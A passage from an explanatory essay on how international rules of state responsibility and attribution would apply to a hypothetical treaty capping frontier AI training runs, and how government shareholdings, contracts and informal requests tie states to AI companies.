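# How rules on state responsibility would shape government ties to AI companies

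## State responsibility for AI companies: the basic rules

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a country has broken an international obligation and what it then owes other countries. Often the country is clearly responsible because a ministry, an army or some other part of its government did the forbidden thing. Responsibility is harder to establish when a company did it. Suppose a group of countries, including the United States and China, concludes a treaty that forbids AI training runs above a certain size. A company in one of these countries then carries out such a run (a "prohibited run"). The company is legally private, but its government owns a fifth of the shares, lent it money for a data centre and buys its models for the defence ministry. Outsiders cannot tell whether any official asked for the run. The other parties want to know whether that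 government has broken the treaty.

Whether a company's training run counts as the government's own would depend on how the treaty is worded, and governments will read that wording before they decide how close to stay to their AI companies. A government would have a reason to sell its shares if owning a fifth of the company were enough, and a reason to rely on hints if nothing less than an order were enough. There is no direct evidence of how strong these temptations are or which kind of treaty duty would best counter them, because no treaty yet limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Any such treaty would start from the general law of state responsibility, which would also govern every point the treaty does not address.

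### What makes a breach

The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, either an act or a failure to act, is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. A run by the government's own laboratory that stays below the size limit is attributable to the state but breaches no obligation. A run by the company that exceeds the limit is what the treaty aims to stop, but it puts the state in breach only if the law treats the company's conduct as the state's, or if the state had some further duty concerning what companies do.

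In law, attribution means treating the conduct of a person or company as conduct of a state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from technical and political attribution. Technical attribution is forensic work on where an operation came from; for a training run, investigators might use chip records and electricity bills. Political attribution is a public accusation, often based on intelligence. Neither establishes legal attribution. Other states could know for certain which company made the run, on which chips and in which building, and still fail to show that it was the government's act. This matters for countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. They require a wrongful act legally attributable to the other state, and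 a foreign minister's accusation does not meet that requirement.

Courts and governments treat most of the Articles as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they follow it and accept it as law. This is particularly true of Articles 4 to 11, on attribution. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. Chen and colleagues cite a United Nations compilation of 392 references to the Articles in 163 cases between 2001 and early 2016, and a further 88 decisions in the 2025 compilation. Two of the four researchers belong to a Chinese team and two to a European one. They did not write on behalf of any government, but their agreement on the attribution rules at least suggests that negotiations for an AI treaty that includes China would not have to start with a dispute over those rules.

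### When a company's act is an act of the state

By default, a state is not responsible for the conduct of a private AI company. A state is an abstraction that can act only through human beings, as Milanovic (2020) writes in *Special Rules of Attribution of Conduct in International Law*, so the law needs rules to identify which people act for it. According to Varga (2020), in *Establishing State Responsibility in the Absence of Effective Government*, a state generally answers for its public authorities and not for private actors, because it is responsible only for conduct on its own behalf. A state is therefore not responsible for a company's conduct merely because the company has its headquarters there, pays taxes there and employs its citizens.

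Three of the Articles make the exceptions that matter most for AI companies. Article 4 treats anything a state organ, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence service, does in its official capacity as state conduct. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials exceed their powers or ignore their orders, so a defence laboratory that made a prohibited run against the minister's express instructions would still put the state in breach. A body that domestic law does not class as an organ can also count as one, but only if it depends completely on the state. Chen and colleagues describe such a body as a mere instrument without any operational autonomy, and give the hypothetical example of an emergency team, part private cybersecurity firm and part government, over which the state keeps full authority. A developer with its own board, customers and research plans falls well short of this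 test, however much public money it receives.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A typical example is a private firm that runs a prison. The article applies only if the firm was acting in that capacity at the time. If a law put an AI company in charge of licensing other companies' training runs, its licensing decisions would be state conduct, but its own training runs would generally remain private, since training a model to sell is ordinary business. A law that gave the company the task of building military AI would be harder to classify, because the Articles don't define "governmental authority" and states differ in what they regard as a public task.

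Most disputes about AI companies would probably depend on Article 8. Private conduct is state conduct if the people involved in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out that conduct. The instructions, direction or control must concern the conduct itself. A ministry's order to carry out the prohibited run satisfies Article 8, even if unwritten. An order to catch up with foreign competitors that leaves the means to the company probably does not.

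The International Court of Justice has set a demanding test for control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, but that this support did not make the contras' abuses American conduct. For the abuses to count as its own conduct, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The court kept this test in its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment.

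The shares, the loan and the defence contracts in the example amount to a good deal less than the contras received. Unless the other parties find evidence that officials steered the run itself, their case under Article 8 fails. Full state ownership of the company would not change that. In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission (2001) treats a state-owned company as separate from the state and presumes that the company's conduct is its own. The presumption does not hold where the company exercises governmental authority, or where the state uses its ownership specifically to bring about a particular result. The prohibited run would therefore be attributable to a government that voted its shares to force it through, but not to one that held every share and left the decision to the managers.

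Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own after the fact by acknowledging and adopting it, which requires more than approval. A government would probably not become responsible for the company's run by congratulating it, but it might by announcing the run as its own project.

### Treaties with their own attribution rule

These rules are defaults that a treaty can replace. Under Article 55, the Articles do not apply to the extent that special rules of international law govern the same matter. Milanovic takes this to include special rules of attribution, since attribution is one of the conditions for a wrongful act. A treaty can attribute to states some conduct that general law treats as private, or exclude some conduct that general law would attribute to them.

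Space law has the best-known example of a state being responsible for private companies. In Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the parties accept international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of non-governmental entities, which they must authorise and continually supervise. On the common reading, if a private satellite company acts contrary to the treaty, its state is responsible even without proof that it instructed the company. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, rather than control of each operation. Varga finds that the Inter-American and European human rights courts have lowered the threshold in a similar way. In cases on public enterprises, the European Court of Human Rights also considers whether a company has enough institutional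 and operational independence from the state. If it does not, the state may have to answer for the company's debts. Of these precedents, the public enterprise cases are the closest to the problem of a state-backed AI developer, although they arose from disputes over unpaid wages and frozen savings.

Milanovic searched humanitarian law, the law on the use of force and European human rights law for special attribution rules. He concluded that such rules are rare and always controversial, and that most of the candidates can be understood in some other way. Article VI of the space treaty, for instance, could be read as a duty to supervise. He would also prefer to keep special rules rare, because attribution rules hold the different fields of international law together and it is hard to justify a special rule for terrorism if there is none for genocide. This objection seems weaker against a new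 treaty than against judges who depart from the general rules on their own, because states that negotiate a special rule have consented to it. But the International Court of Justice will depart from the general rules only for a special rule that is "clearly expressed". An AI treaty with no attribution clause, or only a hint of one in the preamble, would therefore leave its parties with the general test of effective control.

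Writers often describe attribution rules as "strict" or "loose", but they use the words in opposite senses. A lawyer who calls effective control a strict test means that it is hard to satisfy, so states answer for little. Someone who wants strict attribution for AI companies usually means that states should answer for a lot. "Broad" and "narrow" are clearer. A broad rule attributes a company's conduct to a state on the basis of modest ties, such as part ownership or heavy funding, while a narrow rule requires close ties, such as state instructions for the specific act. General international law is narrow. On the common reading, the space treaty's rule is about as broad as possible, because the activity only has to be a national one.

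### Three kinds of treaty duty

How much attribution matters depends on what the treaty obliges states to do. The plainest obligation is a ban on the state's own conduct, such as a rule that no party shall make a training run above the limit. A state can breach this ban only through conduct attributable to it, so in the example, whether the government is in breach depends on the attribution rule. Under the narrow default, it is not in breach on the known facts. It would be in breach under a broad rule that lists a fifth of the shares, or a large public loan, as a sufficient tie, even if its ministers did not know about the run until the press reported it.

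A due diligence duty requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent a harm or a forbidden act, whoever might commit it. The company's run does not have to be attributed to the state. In Varga's scheme, the run is the "catalyst event", and the state is responsible for what its own regulators and police failed to do. Those officials are organs under Article 4, so attribution is seldom in doubt. The dispute is then about what the government knew or should have known, and whether it did what it reasonably could with that knowledge. The government would have a good defence if it had licensed large data centres, inspected them and followed up warnings, and the company had hidden the run by splitting it across several sites. It would lose that defence if it had ignored a whistleblower. As Varga notes, the law does not require a state to control everything that happens within its borders.

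That defence is not available under a duty of result, which the state breaches whenever the forbidden outcome occurs, however hard it tried to prevent it. If each party guarantees that no run above the limit will take place on its territory, the other parties need only establish that the run in the example happened there to show a breach. Attribution hardly matters, because the relevant conduct is the state's own failure to deliver what it promised.

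| Duty in the treaty | What the other parties must show | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on the state's own conduct, narrow attribution rule | Officials instructed the company to make the run, or controlled the run itself | No breach on the known facts |
| Prohibition on the state's own conduct, broad attribution rule | The government had one of the ties that the treaty lists | Breach |
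| Due diligence duty | The government knew or should have known of the risk and did not take reasonable measures | Depends on the government's precautions and its response to warnings |
| Duty of result | The run took place where the state had guaranteed that none would | Breach |

Small changes in the facts would change the result under some rules but not others. If the government had sold its shares and called in its loan a year before the run, it would not be in breach under the broad attribution rule, but the outcome under the duty of result would be the same. If a minister had privately phoned the chief executive to ask for the run, and the company had complied, the government would be in breach even under the narrow rule, but the other parties would have to prove a conversation that left no record.

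None of the rows fits well when a government supplies chips or electricity knowing what the company wants them for, but gives no instruction. Varga calls this collaboration complicity and places it between the duty to protect and attribution. Article 16 of the 2001 Articles covers complicity, but only when a state helps another state. Whether general law has an equivalent for help to private actors is unsettled, so drafters who want to forbid knowing assistance to companies would do well to write the prohibition into the treaty.

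### Where the diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no government has accepted any of these duties for frontier AI development. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Proposals to limit training, such as the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, come from outside government.

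US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, reported the same two points. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report to the other.

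American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, saying this would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

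There was a little more substance in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, and that he spoke out against strong regulation the same day. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it contains no specific commitment on AI.

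A day later, Bessent reported the most concrete result, an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers both his statement and new American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which the Commerce Department had announced three days before the summit. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen observed at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

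None of these understandings limits what a company in either country may train, so the two governments have not yet had to decide whether a training run counts as the conduct of the state or only of the company. The incident channel may raise a mild form of this question before any treaty does, because a government that uses it to report an accident at one of its companies will want to warn the other side without conceding that the accident was an act of the state.

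## How governments hold influence over AI companies

The government in the running example owns a fifth of the company, has lent it money and buys its models. It could end any one of these arrangements without ending the others. If it ended all three, it could still pass laws that bind the company, or phone the chief executive. Each of these channels is a separate state tie. They differ in what they give the government and how easily other states can detect them, so a treaty that attached responsibility to only some ties would leave governments free to rely on the rest.

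| State tie | What the government gains | How visible it is to other states | What giving it up would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | The power to choose the managers, and most of the profits | High, unless holding companies hide the owner | The final say over the company; buyers for so large a stake may be scarce |
| Minority or special shares | Part of the profits; special shares can add a veto over certain decisions | Good for companies on a stock exchange, poor for others | Little for an ordinary stake, more for a veto |
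| Board rights | Early knowledge of plans and a voice in them | Directors' names are often public, their discussions are not | Inside information that is hard to get any other way |
| Funding and computing power | Faster development at home, on the government's conditions | Governments announce large grants but not always cheap loans or computing time | A weaker domestic industry, if rival states keep paying |
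| Procurement and classified contracts | Use of the models, and a large customer's bargaining power | Low for classified work | Capabilities that the armed forces and intelligence services may rely on |
| Legal orders | Obedience, backed by penalties | Statutes are public, individual orders may be secret | No state can give up this power entirely |
| Informal requests | Quick cooperation with little or no paperwork | Very low | Little on paper, but a government can hardly prove that it has stopped asking |

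### Shares and board seats

States own few of the leading AI developers outright. Saudi Arabia chose this model for Humain, the AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025 with the crown prince as chairman. In the United States, the price alone would be an obstacle. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the government take half of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). OpenAI was then worth about $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), so half of it would cost about $425 billion unless the government took the shares without paying.

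Minority stakes are far cheaper, and the Trump administration has acquired them quickly. The first large one was in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, and became its largest shareholder (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg 2026) counts 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion by July 2026. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven 2026) puts the number at 40 in late October, and Klaassen still used that figure in mid-November.

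The Intel stake is large but gives the government little control. It comes with no board seat and no right to inside information, and the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Much of the $8.9 billion purchase price came from grants the government had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking. The deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to an earlier $2.2 billion grant, as Roytburg notes. The government therefore gave up some of its contractual hold over Intel when it became the company's largest owner. It would not lose money by selling, since the stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026, but about a third of the shares were to stay in escrow until Intel met milestones in a Pentagon chip programme.

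Much smaller holdings can give a government more power. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. Smitson (2026), in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, sees a similar arrangement in a tungsten stake that the Pentagon took in 2026. In China, a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a major AI developer, in 2021 and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A treaty that measured state ties by percentage of shares would rank the Intel stake well above the ByteDance one, although only the ByteDance stake put a government appointee on the board.

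Outsiders also struggle to establish what percentage of a company a government owns. The American stakes are spread over at least four agencies, and no central ledger lists them. The government's stake in Intel appears in the company's securities filings, but companies that do not trade publicly make no such filings. Roytburg found that some announced stakes, including nine in quantum computing firms, were closer to preliminary terms than to signed agreements, so even the number of stakes depends on whether preliminary deals count. Two think tanks keep the most useful lists: the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker and the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, which records the terms of each announced deal, with original documents where they exist. Other states could use these lists too, but they would have less information about a government that did not announce its deals.

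### The proposal for public stakes in AI labs

None of the American stakes described so far is in a developer of frontier AI, but in early June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI companies. He said he would probably meet "all the big" developers the following week. White House officials had by then been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year, according to a CNBC report that Deutscher cites. OpenAI would donate the shares, and a public fund would pass on some of the returns to American households. Stan pointed out that no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed at the time.

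On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) gave as context the growing scrutiny in Washington of how people might misuse advanced models and whether ordinary Americans would benefit from the industry's enormous valuations. Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman wanted other leading developers to give 5% as well. At OpenAI's June valuation, its 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion to the government, about as much as the Intel holding.

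The talks appear to have produced no deal by early December. When Klaassen summed up the government's holdings in November, her examples included chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, but not AI labs. This may be partly because the government lacks legal authority. Of the agencies that hold stakes, only the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress set up to invest abroad, has clear statutory power to own shares.

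The proposal is still informative because the company was offering the tie. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, host Sebastian Mallaby mentioned several possible motives besides Altman's stated wish to share the gains from AI. OpenAI might have wanted to win over the public or the president, or to secure government contracts. Mallaby offered these as theories, without evidence. But if companies seek government ties for their own purposes, they, as well as ministries, will resist a treaty that makes those ties burdensome for governments.

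### Money, computing power and contracts

Governments can also support a developer without owning much of it. In China, local governments often do so through investment funds. For example, Reuters reported in March 2025 that state-backed investors from Hangzhou had put 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) into Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models also known as Z.ai. State-backed investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu added 500 million and 300 million yuan within the same month. Cities that make these investments generally hope for local offices, jobs and business, and their goals may differ from the central government's. International law nonetheless treats a city government as part of the state, so a rule that counted public shareholdings would presumably have to add the three cities' stakes together, even if the central government had not coordinated them.

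France has built up its champion, Mistral AI, through several modest ties. The public investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in the company. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded European supercomputer in Italy, for their help with its first model in 2023. In February 2025, President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and the French armed forces ministry has since signed a framework agreement to use the company's models. Yet Mistral remains a private company, and the largest investment it received in 2025, €1.3 billion, came from the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML. No single French tie looks like control, but together they give the government many reasons to protect Mistral and the company many reasons to listen.

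Defence contracts create a similar mutual dependence. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The sums are small for companies of this size, but the contracts bring officials and engineers together on work that outsiders cannot inspect. Other states can see the published contract ceilings but not whether a classified project includes training a new model. These contracts are probably also among the hardest ties to cut, because a defence ministry that stopped buying from private developers would have to build comparable models itself or do without them.

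### Orders and requests

A government that sells its shares in an AI company can still influence the company through legislation. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies prioritise government orders needed for national defence. Almost every state has powers of this kind over the companies on its territory, so a treaty could not sensibly treat having them as a tie. The test would have to be whether a government had used them, which may be secret.

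Informal requests are even harder to detect. A recent example involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, which holds no shares in any AI lab. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He found it unclear whether all of them had complied. Anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that all three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

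The companies' own account does not settle this. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. The statement does not mention a pause, but it says the companies were withholding the exact timeline of their discoveries. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. So the companies seem to have done what the NSA asked while publicly endorsing an argument against doing so.

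That suggests informal influence lasts only as long as the company cooperates. The NSA may have reached the same conclusion. According to Geo News, it is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a right to see important code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The government also depended on the companies to learn of the problem, and the pause did not slow researchers abroad. One source said it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects the whole effort to fail for that reason.

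Encryption may be an unusually easy subject for such requests. Altman called it "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest, and said that officials were right to make these decisions. Companies might resist a request to give up a flagship product. But VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A foreign government that looked only at share registers would have missed all of this. In these reports officials asked companies to hold back, which would presumably further the aims of a treaty on AI development, but they could request a prohibited run in the same way.

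### Why ownership and control come apart

The Intel and NSA cases suggest that a government's influence over a company need not match its shareholding. The US government is Intel's largest shareholder but has promised to vote with the board. It apparently got Anthropic to stop a line of research without owning any of the company. *Beyond Ownership* (2015), by the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, similarly argues that the Chinese state has less control over its state-owned companies, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

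State-owned companies escape control because the state is a distant and divided owner. The agency that formally holds the shares supervises very large corporate groups whose managers know the business far better than it does, and some of those managers have political standing of their own. Private companies come under state influence because they need things only officials can provide, such as licences, credit, land and protection from rivals or regulators. Milhaupt and Zheng found that 95 of the 100 largest private firms, and eight of the ten largest internet firms, had founders or controllers who were current or former members of state or party-affiliated political bodies, such as the people's congresses. Both kinds of firm receive subsidies, enjoy privileged market positions and carry out government policy.

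However, a seat in a people's congress does not prove that the state controls the company, because it may equally help the founder influence the state. Milhaupt and Zheng put considerable weight on this possibility, explaining Chinese state capitalism less by the state's ownership of firms than by firms' capture of the state. In their account, successful companies, whether state-owned or private, cultivate officials and obtain favours in return. Their evidence predates the current AI industry and the campaign against large technology companies that Beijing began in 2020. That campaign left little doubt that the state could impose its will on private firms when it chose to. Their main point has therefore held up well, at least for private companies, but it does not establish who was directing whom in a particular training run.

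An attribution rule based on ownership would be easy to apply, because shareholdings are easier to measure than favours. But it would cover some governments that have little say in what a company does and miss others that have a great deal. Listing more ties in the treaty would help only where other states could observe them. The ties that probably matter most in China, as in the NSA case, are among the least visible in the table.

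### Other reasons for a company's structure

Governments and AI companies already have strong reasons, unrelated to the law of state responsibility, to choose one legal structure over another. The most obvious is money, since frontier development costs more than most governments want to spend on a single company, and private investors make demands about structure before they invest. When the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, it reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the conversion that October.

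Preparing for a stock listing may also lead an AI company to clarify or limit its government ties, even if no treaty requires it, because investors will want to know whether a government can override the board. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking share offerings. Listing also makes the remaining ties easier to see, because stock exchanges require companies to disclose their large shareholders. Zhipu had to do this when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

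AI companies recruit researchers worldwide and pay them partly in shares, which is difficult for a ministry or state laboratory to match. Close security ties with a government can shrink the pool of researchers available to a company. According to Geo News, if the NSA's proposed clearance rules took effect, American developers would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep them out of key cryptography research.

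Government ties can deter foreign customers. A bank or ministry may hesitate to send confidential data to a company that answers to another country's intelligence service, and part of Mistral's appeal in Europe is that it is not American. A company can therefore benefit from being independent of government, or from appearing to be. Sanctions and export controls can have the same effect. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted Zhipu's access to American technology by putting it on a trade blacklist, on the grounds that its AI research helped to modernise the Chinese military. Other Chinese developers therefore have good reason to keep visible military ties to a minimum.

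All of this makes the influence of attribution rules hard to isolate. Suppose that a government sells its shares in an AI company a year after a treaty with a broad attribution rule enters into force. The timing alone would be weak evidence that the treaty caused the sale, because the company may have been about to list or a large foreign customer may have insisted on it. It would be more convincing if governments sold shares in the developers that the treaty covered but kept them in similar technology companies that it did not, or if many stakes fell from above a treaty threshold to just below it. A cluster of stakes below the threshold could mislead without figures from before the treaty, since some may have been that size for other reasons. The US government's stake in Intel, for example, would fall just below a 10% threshold, but the two sides agreed on 9.9% in 2025, when no such treaty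 was in prospect.

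## Whether broad attribution would push governments to distance their labs

Under a broad attribution rule, the government in the running example could reduce its legal risk by using its shares, loan and contracts to ensure that the company never carries out a prohibited run, or by giving up those ties so that a run would no longer count as its own. The rule's drafters would be hoping for closer supervision, but the government might sell its shares instead. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar choice in business, where companies are liable for the wrongs of their employees but usually not for those of outside contractors. Their work suggests that a broad rule would lead to some supervision and some distancing, depending on which ties the rule listed and what else the treaty required.

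### The state as an employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for the harm its employees do at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Sykes and Posner (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law*, argue that state responsibility has much the same economic logic, because it gives a state a reason to control people it can monitor and influence.

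Vicarious liability does not always make a difference. Suppose a shop's truck driver causes an accident. If the driver could pay all the damages, the victim could always collect them, and driver and shop could agree at no cost on how to split the loss, they would split it the same way whichever of them the law made liable. In practice, drivers have limited savings, and victims cannot always identify them or reach them in court. If the shop did not have to pay, neither driver nor shop would have enough reason to prevent accidents. A shop that does have to pay will train its drivers and check on them, and its delivery prices will reflect the cost of accidents.

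Holding employers liable does more good when they can easily tell whether the people they hire are being careful. A homeowner is usually not liable when a plumber floods the house next door. Sykes and Posner think this is sensible because most homeowners don't know what precautions a plumber should take, and a plumbing business can often pay for the damage itself. They apply the same reasoning to states, arguing that a state should be responsible for people's conduct only if it can monitor them at reasonable cost and the remedies against those people are inadequate.

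Like the plumber, a frontier AI company understands its work far better than the ministry does. It may also be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its wealth would not help the other parties, who would have no claim against it under a treaty that binds only states. A very large training run also leaves traces that a government can check without much expertise, such as chip purchases and electricity use. On this reasoning, there is a fairly good case for making states answer for the size of their companies' runs. The case would be weaker for a restriction on training methods, because perhaps only the company's own engineers could verify compliance.

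Sykes and Posner have several reservations about treating states as firms. Economists can predict how a company will respond to liability because they assume it seeks profit, but it is unclear what governments want. Voters can remove a government only at elections, and they seldom vote on breaches of international law. The sanctions are also poorly matched to the harm. A country that breaks World Trade Organization rules faces no formal penalty if it corrects the breach within a reasonable time. In other fields, injured states retaliate, and the harm they inflict may bear little relation to what they lost. Some authoritarian leaders also answer to nobody, so if one decides to break a treaty, the threat of state responsibility cannot induce a superior to stop him.

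They still expect responsibility to have some effect. Reparations use up money politicians would like to spend at home, trade sanctions lead the affected industries to lobby for compliance, and officials who want new agreements need a record of keeping old ones. Authoritarian governments may police their lower officials better than democracies, if the leaders want compliance. But Sykes and Posner knew of no empirical work showing that public bodies respond to liability by taking cost-effective precautions, and they call the idea "an optimistic conjecture".

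Another of Sykes and Posner's reservations is that liability could lead governments to do too little of something useful. A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes will do less of the harmful business, which economists normally count as a benefit. But Sykes and Posner give the example of a country that could halt a genocide but hesitates because it would bear the burden while others would benefit. If it also had to answer for its soldiers' violations, it might decide not to intervene. A government that helps an AI company protect its models from theft, or tests them for dangerous abilities, is in a similar position, since much of the benefit goes to other countries. If this help made the government responsible for the company's training runs, it might stop helping.

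### How liability can discourage control

Employers can often choose whether to hire employees or contractors. The legal difference depends largely on control. Under the traditional doctrine, an employer is liable for harm caused by people whose behaviour it has a legal right to control (Kraakman 1998, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*), so it can avoid liability by giving up that right. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, conclude that the law discourages organisations from taking direct control even where this would be the efficient way to prevent harm. For example, an oil company that knows how to drill safely may hire a drilling contractor and avoid telling it how to drill. They add that the law encourages organisations to hire contractors too poor to pay damages, because the threat of being sued gives such contractors little reason to be careful.

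A government could treat its AI company in the same way. If it had stationed engineers there with the power to halt a dangerous run, it might withdraw them so that nobody could say it controlled the company's training. This could happen even under the narrow default rule of general international law, under which attribution depends on control of the specific run. A broad rule would give governments the same reason to avoid weaker forms of involvement.

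The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described a different problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), one that arises even where a company cannot change its relationship with the wrongdoer. According to Kraakman's summary, monitoring lowers a company's expected liability by preventing some misconduct. But it also raises that liability, because when misconduct happens anyway, the company's own findings make it more likely that others can prove it. If outsiders would otherwise have had difficulty detecting the misconduct, the company may do better to monitor less, or not at all.

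For example, suppose that government inspections reduced the chance of a prohibited run from 10% to 8%, but raised the chance that other states could prove such a run from 20% to 50%. The chance that the government would have to answer for a run would double, from 2% to 4%, even though a run had become less likely. The effect would be much smaller if other states could already detect large runs from satellite images and chip records. Inspections are most useful against runs that a company hides by splitting them across several sites, but the effect would also be greatest for those runs, because the inspectors' files might be the only proof.

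The closest parallel in international law concerns armed groups. In *Ensuring Responsibility*, Hathaway and colleagues (2017) argue that the control tests for attribution can deter states from restraining the groups they support. Suppose a state trains foreign rebels in the laws of war and tells them not to attack a village full of civilians. Both the training and the instruction are evidence that the state controls the rebels, so if they attack the village anyway, that evidence may help attribute the attack to the state. Hathaway and colleagues say only that states with good intentions "might avoid training" such groups for fear that the groups' acts would be attributed to them. They argue from incentives and a hypothetical case, not from an actual decision to withhold training.

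They think the problem is worse under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test of overall control than under the International Court of Justice's test of effective control. Overall control is easier to establish, and it makes the state responsible for everything the group does, including acts the state had forbidden. Under effective control, at least as the court applied it in the Bosnian Genocide case, a state may never be responsible for an attack it told the group not to make, so training the group would carry little legal risk.

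The deterrent does not necessarily keep growing as a rule gets broader. If funding alone were enough for attribution, a state that already paid the rebels would be responsible for their crimes whether or not it trained them, and training would only make the crimes less likely. The same holds for AI companies. If a treaty attributed a company's runs to any government with 10% of its shares, the government in the example, which holds a fifth, would already be responsible. It could send in inspectors without taking on further responsibility, and would have good reason to if it meant to keep the shares. If the treaty also listed inspection agreements as grounds for attribution, the government with most reason to stay away would be one that did not yet have any of the listed ties. A broad rule may therefore lead some governments to move closer to their companies and others to move away, leaving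 fewer in between.

### The distancing argument

The argument that broad attribution would backfire has four premises:

1. Responsibility for a company's prohibited run would be costly to the government.
2. Whether the government is responsible depends on ties that it can change.
3. Loosening these ties would cost it less than the responsibility it expects to avoid.
4. After it has loosened them, no other duty makes it answer for what the company does.

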